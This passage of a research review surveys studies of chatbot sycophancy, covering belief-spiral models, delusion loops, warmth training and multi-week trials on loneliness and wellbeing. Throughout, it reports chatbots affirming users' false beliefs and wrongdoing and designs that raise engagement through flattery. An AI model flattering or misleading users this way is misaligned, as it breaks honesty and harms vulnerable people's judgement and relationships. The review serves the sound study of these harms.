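|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Chandra and colleagues' simulations stop at 100 rounds, which leaves less time for slow spirals, but they show the same pattern. Restricting the bot to true data lowers the risk, but spirals are still significantly more common than with an honest bot, even at π = 0.1.

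The restriction looks this effective partly because the bot chooses from only two data points, a number the researchers picked for convenience. With ten, at least one would support the false answer more than 99% of the time, so the restriction would barely protect a trusting user. A real chatbot usually has far more than ten true things it could mention.

The other remedy is to warn the user. In the model, a warned user knows the bot's strategy but not π, which she estimates from how often the reports match her opinions. Her risk is much lower. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the axis on Chandra and colleagues' chart runs only to 1.5% for warned users, compared with 60% for trusting users. In Konigsberg's shorter conversations, fewer than 0.2% of warned users spiralled.

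Some risk remains because a moderately sycophantic bot is still informative. If half of its reports are honest, the user would be wrong to ignore them all, and in a few conversations the flattering reports will happen to look like honest ones. Spirals among warned users are significantly more common than with an honest bot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Once π reaches 0.6, the rate declines because such regular agreement is easy to detect. Even with the two remedies combined, spirals remain significantly more common than with an honest bot when π is 0.2 or higher. For a warned user, the truthful bot is more dangerous than the inventing one. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selected truths leave fewer statistical signs of flattery.

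A warning also can't supply the information that a sycophantic bot withholds. When π is high, the warned user comes to discount everything the bot says, so her belief stays near 50% and she learns almost nothing in 100 rounds. This may explain Konigsberg's finding that warned users pass on nearly as much "contagion" to the people they later talk to as trusting users do. The measure compares those people with others whose friend had used an honest bot, so a warned user could score badly because she had no knowledge to pass on, even if she spread no false belief.

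Real users may react to a warning in ways the model does not include. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed the flattery and began using the chatbot only for practical tasks. But one user wrote that lonely people come to accept the flattery.

### What the model leaves out

Every simulated conversation has a fixed length, so the model cannot explain why people keep chatting. Longer conversations do give simulated users more chances to cross the threshold, but this is partly by definition. A user who crosses once counts as a spiral whatever happens later, so extra rounds can only add cases. At high values of π, extra rounds add few cases. Konigsberg's rate after 50 rounds is about the same as the rate Chandra and colleagues found after 100. Message counts also couldn't identify the deluded users in this model,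 because users who learn the truth send exactly as many messages.

*Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models emotional-support chatbots whose users decide whether to engage. Suppose a conversation would do Helen good on 30% of evenings, and she will have one only if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. Without further information, she would never start. If the chatbot is designed to maximise engagement, its best strategy is to encourage her on all the good evenings and on 43% of the others. Its encouragement is right half the time, which is just enough to persuade her, so she talks on 60% of evenings. Her losses on the other evenings cancel out her gains on the good ones, so her engagement rises but her wellbeing does not change.

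The strategy works even if Helen knows about it. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, and Chandra and colleagues compare their warned user to a judge who knows how a prosecutor selects evidence but still convicts more often because of that selection. Scepticism does help, because if Helen required a 75% chance, the chatbot could mislead her on only 14% of the bad evenings.

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model also hears only from the bot. If she received one honest report from someone else for each report from an always-sycophantic bot, the effect would be much like lowering π from 1 to 0.5, and the eventual share of spirals would fall from 50% to around 31%. In the model, consulting other people would therefore give a user real but far from complete protection, which she would lose if she stopped.

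Personal questions fit the model less well than questions about vaccines. Everything a chatbot knows about Helen's friend comes from Helen, so its replies should affect her belief much less than new evidence would. If each confirming reply multiplied her odds by 1.1 instead of 1.5, 12 net confirmations would leave her only about 76% confident, and she would need 49 to pass 99%. A false belief about her friend does damage if Helen acts on it, for example by ending the friendship, or if it makes her miserable, but holding the belief is not in itself a fall in wellbeing.

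People may also be less trusting than the unwarned user in the model. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people which way they leaned on various decisions, then let some of them consult a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. Even so, users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people with opposing leanings who had not chatted. This suggests that users discounted the flattery and learned from the rest of what the chatbot said.

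### A clinical account of the loop

Dohnány and colleagues offer a broader account of how chatbots and mental illness might reinforce each other. Two of the researchers have seen similar dynamics at UK clinics, in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. Their paper's title refers to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

In this account, agreement strengthens both Helen's suspicion about her friend and her sense that the chatbot is a companion who understands her. That sense gives her a reason to return that Chandra and colleagues' model does not include, and it may also make her less likely to question the replies. The replies change too, because a language model generates each one from the conversation so far, so a conversation full of suspicion tends to lead to more suspicious replies.

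The account also explains why the same replies might harm one person more than another. People with psychosis often form firm beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a partner that can't reject them, and so miss chances to learn that others are kinder than they feared. Isolated people are likely to talk to chatbots more often and for longer. Chandra and colleagues show that a spiral can occur without faulty reasoning, but on Dohnány and colleagues' account, these vulnerabilities would make one more likely.

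A friend who hears the same worry for the tenth time will usually get tired or change the subject, but a chatbot may continue indefinitely, as Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) point out in *Characterizing the spiral*. They hypothesise that this endless supply of personalised replies combines with sycophancy and the mirroring of users' language to produce delusions, but say this still needs testing.

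Dohnány and colleagues tested part of their account by simulation. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user whose colleagues had not invited them to lunch, with a level of paranoia that varied between conversations, and another copy played the chatbot. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia in each side's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message. This is weak evidence about people, since no human took part and some of the simulated chatbots had been instructed to reinforce paranoia. The researchers acknowledge that much of their proposal is speculative and that they don't know how common the process is.

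*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with *folie à deux* because a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. The term may be only a metaphor, but the two-way influence it describes could still be real.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied whether a chatbot's delusional messages influenced the user's later ones, using the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model that included this influence fitted the logs better than one without it. But on average, the chatbot's earlier messages influenced its own later ones most strongly, roughly tripling the odds of a delusional reply. The chatbot's influence on the user raised the odds of a delusional message by about half. If this is right, making chatbots less agreeable may not be enough, because they also need to be able to abandon a false claim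 they have already endorsed. The logs can't prove cause, however. For example, several nights without sleep could have made a user's messages more delusional, regardless of the chatbot's replies.

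## Experiments comparing validating and neutral chatbots

Several experiments have tested links in the conversation loop, mostly by randomly assigning people to chatbots that affirm them to different degrees. They provide good evidence that chatbots affirm people too readily and that affirmation makes people feel understood. The evidence that it makes them more certain is mixed. For the last two links, researchers have asked people whether they would consult others less or use the chatbot again, but have not observed whether they do.

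### How often chatbots affirm their users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorse things that users have done or plan to do. The article appeared in the journal *Science* and expands on Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. They used three sets of messages:

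| Messages | Number | Humans who affirmed | Models that affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible actions | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

The article describes the first result as 48% more than humans, which appears to mean 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. Its headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. This is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47, even though the third set has no human comparison.

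For the first and third sets, GPT-4o classified each reply, and the researchers calculated an endorsement rate:

Endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + disapproving replies)

The endorsement rate leaves out replies that took no clear position. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice remained. An endorsement rate of 87% therefore means the model openly approved of the user's action in about a quarter of all its replies and openly disapproved in about 4%. When the models took a clear position, they still favoured the user far more often than not, and Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the unclear replies in other ways.

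The Decoder describes one of the examples, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The 51% for Reddit posts is harder to interpret. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was 0% by design, and they asked the models for only a verdict. A model that picked verdicts at random would also have sided with about half of the posters. The models were poor at recognising when a user was in the wrong, but the result doesn't show whether they were biased towards the user or just bad at judging quarrels. According to Scientific American's *AI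 chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, other researchers found that changing the pronouns or tone of such posts can reverse a model's advice, which is some evidence that the models' judgments are unstable.

### How training for warmth increases agreement

Many developers want their chatbots to be warm, especially if people will use them for company or support. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training for warmth also makes models agree with things that are false. The study appeared in *Nature* and had three steps:

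1. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style. The instructions, which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) printed in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, told it to write like the user's closest friend and validate the user's feelings, but to leave all facts unchanged.
2. They trained five models on the rewritten replies. The models ranged from a small one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.
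3. They asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In some versions of the questions, the user also mentioned an emotion or a mistaken belief.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions made more errors in every test, and the difference was larger when the user was sad or mistaken:

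| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might describe coughing as "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

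Further tests make it likely that warmth itself caused the extra errors. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge, and all five did about as well on mathematics. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the training had not simply damaged them. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models were about as accurate as the originals, and some were more accurate.

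The rewritten replies validated feelings without endorsing any false claims, but models trained on them became more likely to endorse false claims. This suggests one way a developer could get sycophancy without rewarding it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from human writing that warm people avoid contradicting others. Ibrahim said in PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* that "warmth is bad" was not the right takeaway, and the *Nature* article proposes training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

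No users took part in this study, and nearly all the questions had a correct answer that the researchers could check, which is usually not true of questions like whether Helen's friend has lost interest in her. The researchers report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too much when giving personal advice. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

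### What a single conversation changes

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults to study how affirmation affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a quarrel. Reddit users had judged the author of each post to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a disapproving one that made the same arguments as the Reddit users. In the second experiment, the researchers repeated this with 801 people and told some of them that the reply came from a person.

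In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and another to treat them as the opposite. The approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval. The scale ran from 0 to 7 for trust and from 1 to 7 for everything else.

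| Outcome | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, human or AI source (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
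| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three statements about apologising, acting to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In the real conflicts, willingness to repair was about 10% lower after the chatbot's approval, while the stated likelihood of using the chatbot again was 13% higher. The effects on people's judgments were smaller than in the imagined quarrels, perhaps because people know much more about their own conflicts than a chatbot can tell them.

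Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody sent the messages.

These results are a small example of divergence between engagement and wellbeing in which wellbeing falls. If a company compared the two chatbots by asking people to rate them or say whether they would come back, it would choose the approving one. But that chatbot also left people less willing to mend a relationship, and relationships are part of wellbeing. However, intention to return and willingness to mend a relationship are both indirect measures. People who say they would come back may not, and a person who feels less like apologising on the day of the experiment may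 still apologise a week later.

It is also unclear whether being less willing to repair the relationship was a bad outcome in the real conflicts. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, such as excluding someone or setting boundaries in a relationship, and had no independent judge of who was at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because many people had already judged the person who wrote about the quarrel to be in the wrong.

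Neither a friendly tone nor the supposed source of the reply significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Participants trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but approval influenced them just as much when they knew it came from AI. Warm wording alone may therefore have little effect on people's judgments. Ibrahim and colleagues' study suggests the risk is that training a model to sound warmer also changes what it says.

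### Flattery or criticism?

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. The researchers compared approval only with disapproval, so people may have been put off by the critical chatbot rather than drawn to the approving one. If Helen told a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend and it called her behaviour morally unacceptable, she might never use it again, but that would not show that flattery would have brought her back. The critical chatbot may also have made people more willing to apologise, while the approving one had little effect.

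Cheng and colleagues explain that they tried neutral replies, but people often interpreted them as approval. Someone who describes a quarrel and hears no objection may reasonably assume they did nothing wrong.

A later study with a neutral chatbot gave a different result. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, whose authors include Cheng, Lee, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, reports an additional experiment in which 1,099 people considered interpersonal conflicts. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing the other person's point of view.

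This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, because blaming someone else differs from feeling in the right, and taking their perspective differs from being willing to apologise. But it suggests that criticism may account for much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found. If so, flattery may harm users mainly by replacing advice that would have changed their minds. The harm to Helen would then depend heavily on whether she would otherwise have asked a frank friend or nobody.

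### Why people feel understood

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five main studies with 3,075 people in total. The researchers preregistered all five, which means they recorded their plans before analysing the results. All five used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to agree with users and support their views. The model tended to affirm people even without such instructions, so for the neutral chatbot they added a second step that removed any validating language from the model's ordinary replies.

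In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would want different kinds of support from either an AI system or someone close to them. They wanted much more emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) from people than from AI. They wanted about as much practical advice from AI as from people.

But the second study, with 391 people, found that a sycophantic chatbot is good at providing what people say they want from those close to them. People rated it higher than the neutral chatbot for emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73). They also said it gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39), but did not find its practical advice significantly better.

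In the third study, 592 people predicted how a conversation about the same problem with a chosen friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had just used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.27). Both effects were somewhat stronger for friends and relatives than for partners. This is a plausible reason why someone might stop asking others for advice, but the researchers did not check whether participants went on to have the conversation.

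### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

In the fourth study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The challenging chatbot questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each 7 to 20 turns long. They chose from 16 topics designed around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement was more likely to do harm. The effects might be smaller in a more typical mix of conversations.

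The sycophantic chatbot differed significantly from the neutral one on only one of the study's four primary outcomes. Its users' preference for seeking personal advice from friends and family rather than the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale (d = 0.33), so they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot as to ask friends and family. Users of the two chatbots did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them, in intellectual humility, or in whether they rated themselves more favourably than others.

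The result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory measure, which the researchers had planned to collect but not to use as a main test. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one (d = 0.26), a difference equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower. It remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, but an effect this small on a secondary measure needs replication.

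Participants with the sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with other people as those with the neutral one (d = −0.05), so there was no sign that it displaced social time. However, a dozen short conversations over three weeks would hardly have taken up enough time to do so. A measure of time would also not detect whether people confided in their friends less while seeing them as often as before.

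The researchers think satisfaction fell because the sycophantic chatbot raised people's expectations of being understood. People felt that other people understood them better than the AI did, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.13 points with the sycophantic one (d = 0.52). Since people did not feel significantly less understood by others, the gap probably narrowed mostly because they felt better understood by the chatbot. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, not the gap, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction. For example, an argument with a partner could make someone feel both less understood by others and less satisfied with their social life.

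The results show little sign of a self-reinforcing loop. The shift in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and then persisted. People felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version, but their certainty and their mood after each session stayed level or fell slightly. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one, which is another reason to doubt that flattery makes people much surer than a neutral conversation would.

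### The comparison with no chatbot

Because the trial included a group without a chatbot, it could have shown whether sycophantic chatbots make people worse off than not using one. The researchers report that emotional wellbeing did not differ between the three chatbots. Using a chatbot had a small positive effect compared with not using one, but they describe this result as only suggestive. The trial therefore provides no evidence that three weeks of sycophantic conversations harmed people's mood, and the conversations may have helped slightly.

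The comparison with people who had no chatbot has two weaknesses. Those people had nothing to do between the first and last surveys, while the others spent 12 sessions thinking about their problems. Writing about those problems in a diary might have helped just as much. The group without a chatbot also did not complete the surveys that measured social satisfaction during the three weeks, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives or the neutral one raised it.

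The researchers found no sign that the average effects hid a vulnerable minority among the groups they checked. People with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more initial trust in AI advice were not affected differently on the primary outcomes. However, the participants were volunteers from the general population, and the trial was not designed to study people with psychosis or other serious mental illness.

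Three weeks may also be too short for some of the harms researchers fear to appear. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that people might lose the skills they need to handle difficult social situations. Such a loss would probably take months or years.

### Would people come back?

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and then chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

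In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, by contrast, participants called the approving chatbot objective about as often as the critical one. People may recognise flattery more easily when they can compare it with something else. Even then, more than half wanted to continue with the flattering chatbot, so offering a choice of styles would probably not protect most users. But 45.4% preferred one of the alternatives, so a company could make its chatbot more candid without displeasing everyone.

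This preference for flattery contrasts with Conlon and Schwardmann's results, but their participants did not discuss personal problems, and their baseline chatbot was already sycophantic rather than neutral.

None of the experiments measured the return rate. In the fifth study, people had only three turns with each chatbot, so they were choosing on a first impression. In the three-week trial, the researchers fixed the number of sessions at 12, so participants who loved a chatbot could not talk to it more often. They also paid a $10 bonus for completing all the sessions, which gave participants who had grown tired of a chatbot a reason to keep using it. Over several months of unrestricted use, a small effect on each decision to return could add up to a large difference in use, or it could disappear as the novelty wore off.

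It is also uncertain how well these specially instructed chatbots represent the ones people use at home. Cheng and colleagues made the comparison more realistic by matching the approval rate of commercial products, but only for short conversations. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a related problem with chatbots that adapt to their users. The chatbots in the three-week trial had no memory of earlier conversations. If Helen had complained about her friend on Monday, a chatbot in the trial would have had no record of it on Thursday, whereas one with memory could have drawn on that complaint to side with her again.

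## Randomised trials of daily chatbot use over several weeks

Most of the experiments on flattery measured reactions to a single conversation. In several longer trials, researchers asked people to talk to a chatbot every day for weeks and measured their loneliness, mood or social life before and after. Such a trial shows harm if chatbot users end up worse off than they would have been otherwise. If they end up about as well off as the comparison group, the trial shows only that the chatbot had no measurable benefit over whatever that group was doing.

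### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, collected more than 300,000 messages from 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes: text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also randomly assigned people to discuss a personal topic each day, a non-personal topic each day, or anything they liked. Combining the three modes with the three types of conversation gave nine groups of about 109 people.

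*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports different results for the assigned conditions in its March 2025 version and its revised abstract. In the March version, voice chatbots appeared to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavier users. Personal topics slightly increased loneliness and tended to lower dependence compared with open-ended conversations. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of mode or conversation type.

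The revised result is safer to rely on. With nine groups and four outcomes, a few differences are likely to appear by chance. Some of the March findings also depended on how much people used the chatbot, which the researchers had not randomly assigned. The conditions may still have made a difference, because a trial with about 330 people using each mode could easily miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

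Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. This held in every mode and for every type of conversation.

This is the trial's best-known finding, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes a day. Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' scores at the start, so the finding isn't simply that lonely people chat more, but the adjustment can't account for things that happened during the month. Suppose chatting has no effect on loneliness, and 50 participants go through a break-up in the second week. They become lonelier and start chatting for 15 minutes a day instead of five. By the end, the heavy users will be lonelier than the light users, even if both groups had the same average score at the start. The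 correlation might look the same even if the chatbot had made the break-ups easier to bear.

The simplest way to test whether longer use makes people lonelier would be to randomly assign how long they chat, for example by asking half the participants to chat for five minutes a day and the other half for thirty. If the thirty-minute group became lonelier than the other, the extra time would be the likely cause.

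### Whom people want to talk to afterwards

A later analysis of the same trial found that the type of conversation did affect what people wanted. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared participants' answers before and after the four weeks about whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a person. Participants could choose both.

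| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Both other types of conversation significantly increased the preference for AI compared with non-personal conversations, but only personal conversations significantly reduced the preference for a person. Most people in every group would still choose a person.

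Personal conversations therefore made people more inclined to confide in AI but did not significantly change how lonely they were or how much they socialised. If people acted on their new preference, engagement would rise while wellbeing stayed flat. Shi and colleagues point out that they measured only what people said they would choose, not whom they actually turned to.

The three groups differed before the trial began. In the personal group, 31.6% would have chosen AI, against 20.2% in the non-personal group, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance in groups of about 330. Selective dropout may explain it. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 remained in the analysis, mostly because others had missed daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot may have been more likely to give up if they were assigned to do so. Shi and colleagues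 adjusted for initial preferences, but those who stayed may also have been more open to changing their minds.

The conversations provide some evidence for the last link in the conversation loop, that users return and confide more. Shi and colleagues used language models to classify the messages and found that, of the chatbot's behaviours, validating the user's feelings was most strongly associated with choosing AI at the end. An increase of one standard deviation in validation went with roughly double the odds (an odds ratio of 1.98), which would raise a 30% chance of choosing AI to about 46%. People who shared more problems were also more likely to choose AI afterwards. The researchers didn't randomly assign validation, so the influence could run the other way. People who were warming to the chatbot may have confided more and received more validation as a result.

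### Five strengths of warmth

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the chatbot's manner depended partly on what each person said to it. Kirk and colleagues controlled it much more precisely. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the model behave in a more relationship-seeking way when added to those activations:

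Steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers set λ, the strength of the steering vector, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as usual. Positive values made it joke, express simulated emotions, claim to have lived experiences and show interest in a relationship with the user. Negative values made it cold and formal. Users can easily override an ordinary instruction to be warm or cold by asking the model to behave differently, but the steering vector was much harder to override in the researchers' tests.

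The model's score on sycophancy tests also rose with steering, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. The trial therefore can't show how much of a relationship-seeking model's effect came from friendliness and how much from agreement.

Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, and 91% of those completed the final session. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK politics and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

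The table compares everyone who had a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) with everyone who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). All differences are in points out of 100, except those for emotional and social health.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average | +0.2 (not significant) |
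| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

With each session, people found the warm models slightly less engaging and the cold ones slightly more so, which shrank the warm models' advantage. At the same rate, the advantage would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but it could also have levelled off. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from a single conversation, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like a warm model later.

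Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by contrast. It increased by about 1.9 points a week across all models, and faster for the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, so the sadness may have been partly a natural response to an ending, like the end of an enjoyable course. But participants also felt less understood as the month went on, and this feeling declined faster with the warm models. If the sadness had come simply from a deepening relationship, they would probably have felt more understood.

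Participants could also choose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot after the study's other tasks. Kirk and colleagues used this choice as a behavioural test of attachment, and 44% of participants said goodbye. Those who did had reported much more sadness than those who didn't (66 points on average, compared with 36). On average, users of the warm models were no more likely to say goodbye than users of the cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest model also did so.

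Kirk and colleagues classified each participant by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell during the month. For 23%, liking fell while wanting rose, a pattern they describe as a sign of dependency formation. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because liking and wanting still tended to move together. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two had changed independently, about 28% would have shown both changes.

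The comparison between the randomised groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 people who had a warm model rather than a cold one, and for every 11 when warm models were combined with emotional conversations. The classification is based on a few ratings of sadness and enjoyment over one month, so showing the pattern does not amount to addiction.

Appeal, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at λ = 0.28. A company that made such a model a little warmer could therefore expect users to like it more and become more attached to it.

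A warm model had no detectable effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The 95% confidence interval was narrow, from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so this is stronger evidence than a typical null result, and any effect in either direction was probably tiny. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connectedness, the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10, so a small benefit remains possible.

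Warmth increased people's attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship, but did not measurably improve or worsen their health. Because this comparison is between warm and cold chatbots, it would miss any benefit or harm that both shared.

### Conversations about personal problems

Participants in the emotional group chose from topics about health, careers and relationships. Those in the political group debated UK policies with the chatbot, which argued in favour. After a month, the emotional group had worse emotional health by 0.06 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). This difference is very small, about two-thirds the size of the improvement people gained from deactivating Facebook in 2018.

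The emotional group also scored 8.6 points higher than the political group on reliance on the chatbot and 7.5 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship in future, but found the conversations less helpful. So emotional conversations made people intend to use AI more but left their wellbeing lower than political conversations would have, though this divergence was small.

Kirk and colleagues ran a second study to test whether the emotional conversations made people worse off than they would have been without a chatbot. In it, 1,506 people had a single session and then no further contact with the chatbot for a month. Emotional health in the emotional group ended up about the same as in this single-session group (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). In the political group it was 0.09 standard deviations better than in the single-session group, although the reported confidence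 interval, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on that estimate and may contain a misprint.

Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that conversations about personal worries may have taken the place of more beneficial ones, rather than causing direct harm. For example, someone who spends ten minutes a day discussing their worries may miss the benefits of a stimulating argument about housing policy. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the daily or single-session study, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

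In the single-session study, one conversation with a warm model had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later. Four weeks of conversations did have an effect, which suggests that repetition matters and that single-conversation experiments could miss a change in what people want.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) also compared personal conversations with impersonal ones. In this trial, researchers asked 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes, rather than daily, and followed them for two to three weeks. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests.

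At the follow-up, 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Among people who had described their problem as very severe, the rate was still 62%. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group's wellbeing was 0.09 points lower than the hobby group's on the study's combined scale, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it. This was also true in the hobby group, so the content of the personal advice probably wasn't the reason. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better a few weeks later.

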